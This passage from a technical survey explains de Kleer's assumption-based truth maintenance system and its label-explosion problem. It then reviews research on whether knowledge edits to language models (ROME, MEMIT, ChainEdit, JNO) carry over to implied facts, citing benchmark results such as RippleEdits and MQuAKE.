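| e: both records are current | {{A, C}} | {} |

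Only e loses its support. The single context that contained all five statements has split into two, one with A and b and the other with C and d. The program can keep drawing conclusions in both, but it will never combine a conclusion that needs A with one that needs C, because any environment containing both A and C is a nogood.

The contradiction stays contained only because the problem solver recorded A and C as assumptions. If it had entered them as premises, the contradiction would follow from the empty environment. The empty environment is a subset of every other, so no environment would be consistent. De Kleer advises reporting this case to the user as an error.

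### Retraction as a choice of context

Because a label is complete and minimal, the system can check whether a belief holds in a consistent environment by testing whether that environment includes all the assumptions of at least one environment in the belief's label. De Kleer's program stores each environment as a string of bits, one per assumption, which makes this check very fast.

Retracting an assumption then requires no relabelling. We find out what the program should believe without Anna's job by asking about the environment {L} instead of {J, L}. Paris and French both hold there, because each has {L} in its label. If we also drop the lease, the environment is empty and neither holds. We restore the job by asking about {J}. Almeida and Casals list such what-if analysis among the system's advantages over one that holds a single context.

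Withdrawing an inference is harder. The problem solver has to add an extra assumption to the justification in advance, then contradict that assumption to withdraw the inference. The system can also delete a justification outright, but de Kleer calls this a bad idea. If a nogood depended on the deleted justification, the system must restore the more specific nogoods it had discarded as redundant, and this could change any label in the network.

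Labels also work when a belief has more than one reason, a case where Gärdenfors's attempt to recover reasons from a ranking of beliefs failed. The label {{J}, {L}} shows that either the job or the lease is sufficient for "Anna lives in Paris".

A reader can still mistake a label for a list of direct reasons. Two beliefs can have the same label even though neither is a reason for the other. If the employer's record also gave Anna's job title, "Anna lives in Paris" and "Anna is an accountant" would both have the label {{A}} and would hold in the same contexts. Only the justifications, which the system also keeps, show that both beliefs come from that record.

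The same structure is still in use. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that automates research and records which sets of evidence are enough to support each claim. The paper compares each piece of base evidence to an assumption in de Kleer's design, and the sets that support a claim to the claim's label.

### How labels explode

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, since each assumption can be present or absent. De Kleer still considered the system practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions. The system never lists all the environments, and a contradiction often involves only a few assumptions, which means it rules out a large share of the environments. For example, a nogood with two assumptions eliminates a quarter of them. De Kleer argued that it is not easy to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every environment, unless the problem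 has exponentially many solutions.

But an ordinary-looking problem can have that many solutions. Suppose a program has to work out whether all sixteen members of a committee attended a meeting. It can conclude that a member attended by assuming either that the register is right about that person or that the clerk's memory is. The label of "everyone attended" has to list every way of choosing one assumption for each member, so it contains 2¹⁶, or 65,536, environments. Ngair and Provan (1992), in *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving*, show that n + 1 justifications and 2n assumptions are enough to produce a label with 2ⁿ environments.

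They also tried a network of this kind with 32 assumptions. When the program kept only environments of at most eight assumptions, its labels held 656 environments and took 15 seconds to compute. Raising the limit to sixteen brought the total to 66,192, and the program ran out of memory after about 100 minutes.

McAllester asks why anyone would prefer such a system when one with a single context can answer each query in time proportional to the size of its constraints. One reason is that looking up an answer in a stored label is faster than switching contexts, as long as the labels stay small. Another is that some programs need the labels themselves. In fault diagnosis, for example, the smallest sets of assumptions that explain an observation correspond to the smallest sets of possible faults.

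The choice therefore depends partly on how often a program changes its assumptions. In their textbook, Forbus and de Kleer recommend Doyle's kind of system when changes are rare and de Kleer's when they are frequent. In 1987 Reiter and de Kleer described a third option, which is to store the justifications as they arrive and work out the supporting environments only when a query needs them. This makes updates fast and queries slow, so it suits a program that receives a lot of information and makes few queries.

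Defaults can also make labels grow exponentially. The basic system has no outlists, so it can't directly record that Anna lives in Paris *unless* she works remotely. Ngair and Provan examine a later proposal that represents the absence of an assumption by a second assumption. The extra justifications this proposal adds have the same form as those in the committee example, and they can produce a label with 2ⁿ environments before the program has recorded anything else.

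### Keeping labels small

The simplest precaution, and the one the textbook recommends, is to make fewer assumptions. Limiting the justifications is less effective. Ngair and Provan prove that labels can still explode when every justification is short, because justifications can form long chains. Labels can also explode when every chain is short, because a single justification can have many antecedents. Limiting the length of both justifications and chains prevents an explosion, but few interesting problems fit within those limits.

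In *CATMS*, DeCoste and Collins (1991) compress the labels instead. In the committee example, their system could treat "member 1 attended" as an assumption, while recording that the register or the clerk's memory implies it. After it does this for all sixteen members, the label of "everyone attended" needs only one environment, containing the sixteen attendance assumptions.

Storing less means that each query takes more work. Suppose we ask whether everyone attended, assuming that the register is right about each member. The system first expands this environment by adding every assumption that it implies, including the sixteen attendances, and then makes the usual comparison. The system can also turn an ordinary belief into an assumption when it is about to merge large labels. DeCoste and Collins found that avoiding merges with more than about 50 combinations worked well on many problems.

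They compared the compressed system with de Kleer's on two tasks for a program that reasons about physical systems. One task involved liquid flowing between two containers, and the other a mechanical linkage.

| | Containers, standard | Containers, compressed | Linkage, standard | Linkage, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average environments per label | 1.73 | 1.15 | 9.91 | 1.46 |
| Environments in total | 188 | 135 | 4,270 | 810 |
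| Running time in seconds | 36.4 | 33.5 | 479.9 | 244.4 |

Compression halved the running time on the linkage problem but made little difference on the containers. The linkage problem had inspired the new design, so it may be an unusually favourable test. But the compressed system still lacked many of the programming refinements that made de Kleer's system fast.

Ngair and Provan object that compression doesn't help when no assumption follows from others. This is true of compression alone, but turning ordinary beliefs into assumptions adds assumptions that do follow from others. A more lasting limitation is that some diagnostic programs use the full labels, so the system would have to undo the compression for them.

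Ngair and Provan's own remedy is to score each environment, for example by counting its assumptions, and discard any that scores above a limit. Adding an assumption must never lower the score. Any environment built from a discarded one would then also be over the limit, so the system loses no environment within the limit. If it finds no support for the belief in question, it raises the limit and continues.

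The method works well when the costs suit the problem. In the network with 32 assumptions, Ngair and Provan gave half of the assumptions a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of 100. The program found a lowest-cost environment for every belief in less than 0.2 seconds.

Labels computed in this way are still sound, consistent and minimal, but they are complete only up to the limit. With a limit of fifteen assumptions, "everyone attended" would have an empty label, even though 65,536 environments support it. An empty label would then mean only that no environment of fifteen or fewer assumptions supports the belief.

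*Focusing the ATMS* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1988) describes another approach, which reduces the problem solver's work. The problem solver chooses one environment as its current focus and applies only the rules whose conditions hold there. For example, a program designing a computer chip could stop elaborating a design it had set aside, even though the design was still consistent. But the system still updates labels throughout the network, whether or not they matter to the current focus.

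Such measures made a large difference in diagnosis. *Focusing on Probable Diagnoses* (de Kleer, 1991) reports that the approach was useless for devices with more than a handful of components without a carefully designed architecture. A design that addressed the various causes of the explosion made it practical for devices with about 3,000 components.

### What both systems need from outside

De Kleer's system, like Doyle's, works only with the justifications it receives. A label is complete if it covers everything that follows from those justifications, even if they leave out a great deal. Reiter and de Kleer note that the problem solver may have failed to draw a relevant conclusion, or may have drawn it without passing it to the system.

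The problem solver also has to recognise when two statements express the same belief, because de Kleer's system doesn't interpret its nodes. If "Anna lives in Paris" and "Anna's home is in Paris" have separate nodes, support for one doesn't count as support for the other. The problem solver or its designer must also decide what to treat as an assumption, which de Kleer says can be difficult.

Neither system can determine which assumption is wrong. Doyle's backtracking picks one to give up, sometimes arbitrarily, and de Kleer's system leaves the choice open. The textbook's version of the Nixon example starts from a rumour of a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican. The program assumes that the man exists, that Quakers are pacifists, and that Republicans are not. The three assumptions together form a nogood, but any two of them are consistent. The system can therefore list three ways to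 restore consistency, each by giving up one assumption, but it has no basis for choosing among them.

A cost function can rank the possibilities, as entrenchment does in the AGM account, but someone has to supply the costs. Ngair and Provan suggest basing them on what is already known about the solutions, for example that at least one of them needs only a few assumptions. A fault-finding program can also take another measurement that distinguishes between the suspects. For Anna's two records, the equivalent would be to ask her where she lives.

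## RippleEdits: do the facts implied by an edit change too?

Nobody gives a language model the justifications that Doyle's and de Kleer's systems depend on. An edit that moves Ana to the clinic in Braga contains only her name, the relation "employer" and the new answer. To change its answer about her manager too, the model has to use whatever it learned in training.

Early tests of editing methods mostly checked whether the model gave the new answer and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, which also tests the facts implied by the edit. The paper tested editing methods on models from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Newer models have long surpassed these, so the scores are out of date, but current editing methods still build on the ones tested.

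### How ROME, MEMIT and MEND change a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes causal tracing, the experiment that led to ROME. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran each sentence again with random noise added to the subject's name, which often made the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value, to see how much this helped the model recover the correct answer.

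Across 1,000 sentences, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers inferred that the network's middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

As in the algebra of the first section, such a layer has weights W that turn an input k into an output Wk. ROME edits it in three steps:

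1. **Find the input k.** ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the layer's input at the end of the name.
2. **Find the output v.** It searches for an output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages outputs that change how the model continues "Ana is a", so that Ana remains a person and a nurse.
3. **Change the weights.** It adds Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v − Wk is again the gap between the new output and the old one.

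The matrix C summarises the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads a sample of Wikipedia. It steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The resulting change disturbs the layer's other outputs less than any other change that produces exactly v from k.

Other facts enter the formula only through C, which treats them all as facts to preserve. The formula has no term for facts that should change with the edit, such as Ana's manager and city.

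The choice of k causes further problems. These models process text from left to right, so the layer's input at the end of "Ana" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention her employer or her birthplace. The edit replaces the output for that input, and both facts depend on that output. An implied fact about somebody else has a different input, so the edit may hardly affect it.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to large batches of facts and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the exact new output while MEMIT uses the closest fit across the batch. MEMIT still treats each fact separately, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require two edits.

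Finetuning on a new fact starts by computing a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make the new answer more likely. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small extra networks to turn that gradient into a more targeted change. According to *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the training examples for these networks include paraphrases of the edited fact and irrelevant facts that should stay the same. Neither group includes facts that the edit implies.

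### The six tests

RippleEdits represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). An edit replaces the object or adds another. In the paper's running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Change facts that follow from the edit by a rule | Nicholas's sibling is Prince |
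| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Keep other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
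| Relation specificity | Keep the subject's unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same |

The first four tests look for missing ripple effects and the last two for side effects.

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of such triples. One set contains 2,000 facts that people had recently added or changed there, so the edits are true and probably new to the model. The other two sets each contain 1,000 false edits, such as making London the capital of France. One covers randomly chosen subjects and the other covers popular ones. The three sets total 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions.

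Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer afterwards. They also dropped any question that relied on facts the model hadn't known beforehand. For example, before changing who a man's mother was and asking about his siblings, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. This left GPT-2 with 29% of the questions about recent facts and 71% of those about popular subjects. The remaining failures are therefore hard to attribute to missing knowledge or a failed edit.

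The filtering also gives each combination of model and method a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 100 of the edits about popular subjects, but its scores were based on as few as 18 and as many as 99 edits, and it warns against comparing the scores directly.

### Somebody still has to write the rules

Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations to decide which facts an edit implies. For each relation, they listed the others that depend on it. For instance, changing someone's mother may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The researchers then wrote a rule for finding each new answer, such as that a person's siblings are their mother's children.

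These rules work like the justifications in a truth maintenance system, because a person decides what depends on what and a program applies the decision. But Doyle's system uses the justifications to update its beliefs, while RippleEdits uses the rules only to produce the answer key and never gives them to the model.

Writing down the rules doesn't determine which belief to give up. In the table above, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains Nicholas as a sibling. Yet one of Cohen and colleagues' example rules is that siblings have the same mother, which would make Nicholas's mother Prince's mother. Either answer could be right, depending on whether Nicholas has joined Prince's family or Prince has joined his.

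Dong and colleagues run into the same problem when an edit makes two people siblings. Either one could take on the other's father, but the two updates can't both be right. Their program stores both updates and lets the user choose, much as de Kleer's system lists the ways to resolve a contradiction without picking one.

The rules also cover only facts within two steps of the edited fact. RippleEdits doesn't check, for example, that the model still gives the same population for Poland after an edit changes the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

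### What the first tests found

Averaged over the six tests, the weight edits scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and method. Subject aliasing raised these averages, since no combination scored below 86.8% on it. The results for GPT-2 on four of the harder tests, averaged over the three sets of edits, were much lower:

| Test (% correct) | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
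| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is the most discouraging result for precise editing. GPT-2 could state all of these facts correctly before the edit, and the edit did not imply that any of them should change, but it lost more than 60% of them. That is roughly what one would expect if facts about the same subject share an input.

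Popular subjects were especially hard. When ROME edited GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on a popular subject, so more of them have to change with an edit. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the filtering kept 34% of GPT-J's questions about random subjects and 76% of those about popular ones.

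The best results came from a method that left the model's weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and asked the same questions. This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and 29 points higher on LLaMA, which has 7 billion. With the fact in its prompt, LLaMA did about as well on two of the three sets as GPT-3, which is 25 times larger.

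Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. In at least 68% of them, the model had stopped giving its old answer. They describe these as erroneous changes to the model's knowledge, but they include replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery". For LLaMA after a ROME edit, 20.5% of the failures were the old answer, 34.5% were wrong answers or unrelated text, and 45% were replies that declined to answer. When the new fact was given in the prompt instead, 71% of LLaMA's failures were replies that declined to answer.

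A model that declines to answer has dropped the old belief ("out", in the terms of a truth maintenance system) without adopting a new one. RippleEdits counts this as a failure, which is fair when the edit determines the new answer. Declining would be correct if the edit left the question open, but the benchmark has no such questions.

### Longer chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well. Another example uses two edits, one making James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and the other moving the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model is then asked in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.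 The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where the film studio Pixar is based, to Beijing.

Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly. After ROME edits it gave the new correct answer to 7.4%, and after MEMIT edits to 7.0%. Yet in 84.6% of the ROME cases, the model could state every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately, so it usually failed to combine facts it could recall.

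Asking the edited model to write out its steps raised ROME's score to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's score when asked to do the same. This likely helps because writing "James Watt" turns the rest of the problem into an ordinary question about James Watt. Without the written name, the model may lack the input it needs to recall the later facts in the chain.

Zhong and colleagues instead proposed MeLLo, a method that stores each edit as a sentence outside the model. The model splits a question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. It then looks up the most relevant stored edit and corrects the draft if the two conflict. Because MeLLo works out each answer afresh, it has no old conclusions to find and update. GPT-J scored 38.9%, almost the same as before editing, when the store held only the edits for one question. When the store held the edits for 3,000 questions, GPT-J scored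 14.2% and the larger GPT-3.5 scored 30.9%.

The first release of that 3,000-question set had a serious flaw in its answer key. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in 998 cases, an edit belonging to one question changed the correct answer to another, but the key didn't reflect the change. This matters most when many edits are in force at once, as they are in MeLLo's store. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, and the scores given here are from the revised version of their paper. The collapse after weight edits doesn't depend on the flaw, since those tests applied the edits for one question at a time.

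### Why changes spread to the wrong facts

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared gradients to look for a way to predict which implied facts change. The gradient of an answer shows which weights make that answer more or less likely, so it roughly indicates where the model stores the fact.

If an edit moves the weights a small step η along the gradient g of one answer's log-probability, the log-probability of another answer, with gradient g′, changes by about η(g·g′). The second answer also becomes more likely if the two gradients point the same way, and its probability hardly changes if they are at right angles. This is only a guide for ROME and MEMIT, which don't simply follow the gradient.

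Among facts that should have changed, the similarity of the gradients correlated with how well the change carried over, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. Qin and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that one causes the other.

Three kinds of failure fit this picture. In each, the edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** The model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentence and its negation have very similar gradients, so the edit pushes both towards the same answer.
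- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model says "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer has a gradient much closer to that of the edited fact.
- **Other languages.** An edit made in English often fails when the question is in Chinese, or the reverse. The gradients in the two languages have almost nothing in common.

Qin and colleagues describe all three as cases of low similarity, but their own results on negation show high similarity. That makes more sense, because high similarity helps when the two facts should change together and does harm when they shouldn't.

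Two years later, in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) presented a simpler and stronger predictor called CLaRE. It compares the model's internal states for two facts, taken from one middle layer at the end of each subject's name. It needs no gradients and no trial edit. They tested it on three models with five editing methods, using 1,000 pairs of an edited and an unedited fact for each model. CLaRE correlated with how far the unedited fact moved at 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. They had chosen the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which probably makes the correlations higher than for pairs picked at random.

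CLaRE predicts how much an edit will change an answer, but not whether the new answer will be correct. An edit about a politician can disturb a fact about music if the model represents the two similarly. The measure is therefore useful for listing facts to protect or to check after an edit. It can't identify which facts ought to change, because the model can represent two facts similarly even when neither logically depends on the other.

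Even where two facts should both change, a strong overlap can get in the way. Huang and colleagues found that implied changes went through most often when the layer's inputs for the two facts were moderately similar. When the inputs were very similar, success could fall again. For two facts with inputs k₁ and k₂ and required outputs v₁ and v₂, their argument comes down to

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W + Δ‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

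where ‖W + Δ‖ is the most that the edited layer can stretch any input. If the inputs are almost identical and the outputs have to be far apart, the layer needs very large weights, and those are likely to disturb other facts.

### Editing the implied facts directly

When an edit doesn't also change the facts it implies, one remedy is to derive those facts first and edit them too, as Dong and colleagues' ChainEdit does. It searches Wikidata for relations that regularly go together, for example that a person's mother is usually the spouse of their father. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model then judged how generally each one holds, and the researchers kept about 180.

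In the paper's example, an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. ChainEdit finds the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, queries the model for Carol's spouse, and gets "Mary". It then edits both facts together, so that Alice's father is Carol and her mother is Mary.

With MEMIT on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. The share of edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles multiple edits about the same subject badly. A modified version, MEMIT-Merge, raised that share to 98.2% and reached 61.5% on logical generalization. Scores on questions that combine two facts improved much less, from 33.2% to 39.5%.

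Dong and colleagues also checked whether gaps in the model's knowledge caused the original failures by removing every question that depended on an intermediate fact the model didn't know. Without ChainEdit, logical generalization was still only 19.5%. It rose to 33.1% when they put the intermediate fact in the prompt, so the model usually failed to draw the conclusion even when given that fact.

ChainEdit would do worse on relations for which it has no rule, and Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the same relations that RippleEdits tests. The rules and the benchmark's questions both come from Wikidata. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rules multiply.

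The method also does not record why it made each change. If a later edit gives Alice a different father, the same rule will supply a new mother. But if someone only withdraws the claim about Carol, the rule supplies no replacement, and Mary remains Alice's mother. Doyle's system would have the same problem if a problem solver entered a conclusion as a premise.

Huang and colleagues start from the same kind of rules and add a list of nearby facts to protect. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), computes the new outputs for all the implied facts together before changing the weights. It limits changes to facts whose inputs resemble those of protected facts, and it avoids giving very different outputs to facts with similar inputs. JNO rejects an edit if the planned outputs still wouldn't produce the intended answers, which happened with 3.7% of requests.

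They tested it on 839 edits about popular subjects, made in batches of ten to the same copy of the model. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, next to the best score that any of nine other methods achieved on each test:

| Test (% correct) | JNO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96.2 | 99.2 |
| Logical generalization | 72.1 | 63.1 |
| Combining two facts | 58.2 | 49.3 |
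| Subject aliasing | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Relation specificity | 72.4 | 58.7 |
| Preservation | 63.8 | 49.7 |

The other methods received the same lists of implied and protected facts, so their scores are not comparable with those in Dong and colleagues' tests. In this comparison, JNO reduced both kinds of failure at once, which earlier methods had struggled to do. It still got more than a quarter of the logical implications wrong and lost or changed a similar share of the facts it should have left alone.

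When Huang and colleagues made JNO carry out every request, including the few it would otherwise refuse, logical generalization fell to 66.4% and relation specificity to 66.5%. Those few edits could not account for the drop by themselves, so carrying them out probably damaged other facts in the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that MEMIT disturbs other facts more and more as it makes one edit after another.

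The quality of the lists matters too. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30% of the listed facts with facts from other edits, logical generalization fell from 72.1% to 64.8%. No list can be complete either, and they point out that two edited models could give the same answers about every listed fact and still give different answers about a missing one.

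## Editing a small model trained on a world with known dependencies

An edit can make another fact more or less likely without settling it, and hand-written rules like those behind RippleEdits don't cover such cases. Hase and colleagues give the example of telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, then asking how likely the species is to be venomous. Writing an answer key for such questions is hard because it takes expertise, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty. When experts fall into two camps, averaging their estimates gives a number that represents neither camp.

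False edits are harder still, because they don't determine what else should change. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) ask what should follow from an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 award as basketball's most valuable player to Reggie Miller. Miller might have played for Jordan's team, or Jordan's team might never have reached the finals.

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model from scratch on an invented world. They set the dependencies between facts themselves, so they could calculate which beliefs the model should have after any edit.

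### The invented world

They took names and facts from Wikidata and arranged ten relations in pairs, so that the first of each pair affects the second:

- place of education affects occupation
- place of birth affects citizenship
- playing position affects sports team
- sport affects time zone
- the kind of thing something is affects its country

The first fact in a pair is "upstream" and the second is "downstream". For example, someone who attended a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. The probabilities come from how often the two facts occur together in Wikidata.

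A program then generated a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a simple formal language. A typical sentence is "Arthur Green occupation architect". For each fact, the program drew ten sentences. At least six had the correct answer and the rest could have other answers, so the evidence is noisy. Other sentences label claims as true or false, or combine claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus covers 100,000 facts, about a fifth of which have a known upstream fact.

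The model has 83 million weights and could recall more than 90% of the facts after five passes through the corpus. Hase and colleagues edited it with LoRA, which finetunes a model by learning a small correction to chosen layers while keeping the original weights unchanged. They used a correction of rank one, the smallest possible, which makes the method very similar to ROME. Each edit took 40 training steps on the new fact.

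### Calculating the right answer

The answer key comes from a Bayesian model, which holds a probability for every possible answer and updates it by counting evidence. For a subject s and a relation r, it starts with one imaginary observation of each answer. If the corpus contains answer o a total of n(o) times, its probability is

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers o′. For a downstream fact, the Bayesian model averages over the possible upstream facts:

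p(d | s) = Σ p(d | u) · p(u | s).

Here d is a possible downstream answer, such as an occupation, and the sum runs over every possible upstream answer u, such as a school.

Suppose a tiny world has two schools, nursing and law, and two occupations, nurse and lawyer. Eight sentences say Ana attended the nursing school, and two say she attended the law school. Adding one imaginary observation for each school makes the probability that she attended the nursing school 9/12, or 75%. Suppose also that everyone's records imply that 90% of people from the nursing school are nurses and 90% of people from the law school are lawyers. The probability that Ana is a nurse is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

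Suppose an edit places Ana at the law school. Hase and colleagues treated an edit as extra observations of the new fact, using the smallest number that brings the fact's probability to 95%. Ana's edit takes 168 observations, because (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 0.95. The probability that she is a lawyer rises from 0.30 to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the best answer about her occupation changes from nurse to lawyer.

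### The edit succeeds and the consequence doesn't follow

Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 test cases. About half the edits reinforced the corpus's main answer and half contradicted it. The table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's most probable one. The last two columns cover only the edits that should have changed the downstream answer.

| Question (% correct) | All edits, before | All edits, after | Downstream answer should change, before | Downstream answer should change, after |
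|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| The downstream fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| The downstream relation, for another subject | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

The fall from 97% to 1% probably happened because the correct answers changed while the model kept most of its old ones, not because the model lost knowledge. In one example, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change.

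Another set of edits, which corrected facts the language model had failed to learn, supports this reading. The Bayesian model already had those facts right, so the correct downstream answers should have changed little. Accuracy on the downstream facts was 100% before these edits and 97% after. Side effects on other subjects were also small, so in this experiment the edits mostly changed too little.

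In cases where the downstream answer should have changed, the average gap between the language model's probability and the Bayesian probability also grew, from 0.34 to 0.59.

Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent. A model that completes "Ana educated at" with the law school should also rate the full sentence as true. Across all edits, the average gap between the probability of the completion and the probability that the sentence is true rose from 0.40 before editing to 0.52 after, so the edits taught the model to produce sentences without teaching it to rate them as true.

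The model did poorly on three other checks both before and after editing. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one, but their sum was off by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. The errors for "and" (0.34) and "or" (0.21) didn't change. Hase and colleagues describe all these checks as basic axioms of probability, but the ones for "and" and "or" also assume that the two claims are independent, which is reasonable here because they picked the second claim at random. The model seems never to have learned what the connecting words mean, so editing didn't cause these errors.

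### Whether the model had learned the dependency

An edit to Ana's school can change the model's answer about her occupation only if the model infers her occupation from her school. The corpus contains about ten sentences on each person's occupation, so the model may have memorised the occupations directly and still scored 97% before the edit.

The answer key pools those sentences into a table of occupations by school and gives them no separate weight as evidence about the person they describe. This is correct in the invented world, where the program drew each person's occupations from the frequencies for their school. But a reader who didn't know that would take ten reports that Ana is a nurse as good evidence that she is one, wherever she studied.

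If the school is the only recorded justification for "Ana is a nurse", a truth maintenance system drops that belief when the school changes. If the reports of her occupation are a second justification, the system keeps the belief, as it kept "Anna lives in Paris" when Anna lost her job but not her lease. So the 1% shows that the edit didn't spread, but it is weaker evidence that the model was irrational to keep its old answer.

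In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) found signs that small models memorise implied facts separately. They trained models with 31 million weights on artificial facts that follow patterns such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing the employer with ROME, LoRA or finetuning of all the weights almost never changed the implied home, so the failure isn't limited to rank-one LoRA.

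The amount each model could store also suggests memorisation. A model trained on unconnected facts could learn about 120,000 subjects, but one trained on the connected facts could learn only about 80,000. Iofinova and Alistarh estimate that a table of employers' locations would take only about 41,000 bits, compared with 21 million for the unconnected facts. A model that looked up the home through the employer would therefore have needed little extra capacity.

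Edits did spread in a simpler world, where Iofinova and Alistarh gave two relations two possible values each and made them always match. After a ROME edit to one relation, the model's answer for the other changed to match about 90% of the time. This test is easier to pass, since with only two values almost any change to the second answer makes it correct.

How much a model learns about a dependency varies with its training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, 2026) tested whether small models had learned rules such as "if A is B's father, B is A's son". They gave each model one statement about people who weren't in its training text and asked it to complete the reverse. With 10,000 training examples, models got 95% right if each example had appeared in ten different wordings, and 13.5% if it had appeared in only one. They didn't edit the models,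 but the result matters here because the formal language in Hase and colleagues' corpus has no paraphrases.

The most direct qualification comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained 27 models, each with 206 million weights, on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out who the mothers and fathers were. Every model memorised its training facts, but only some could work out the missing parents. They had trained all of those with a fairly strong penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising, but some models trained with that penalty still couldn't work out the parents.

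In a successful model, each relation behaved like a matrix M for which the score sᵀMo is high when the relation holds between a subject s and an object o. The model can therefore derive one relation from another. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gives the one for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives the one for "father". Kim and colleagues report that edits spread correctly to reversed and dependent facts in models with this structure. In models without it, the direct edit could succeed while the related facts stayed wrong. However, comparing trained models doesn't show that the structure alone makes the difference.

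An edit can also damage a structure the model has learned. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer model on 2,048 entities in three separate rings. Each fact names the entity a given number of places from another on the same ring. Before editing, the model correctly answered 94% to 99% of questions about facts it hadn't seen but could infer. They then used ROME to change some of its correct answers to false ones. Moving an answer by one place lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on a ring that should have been unaffected, and moving it by two places lowered accuracy by 67 points. The edits had distorted the ring shapes in which the model represented the entities.

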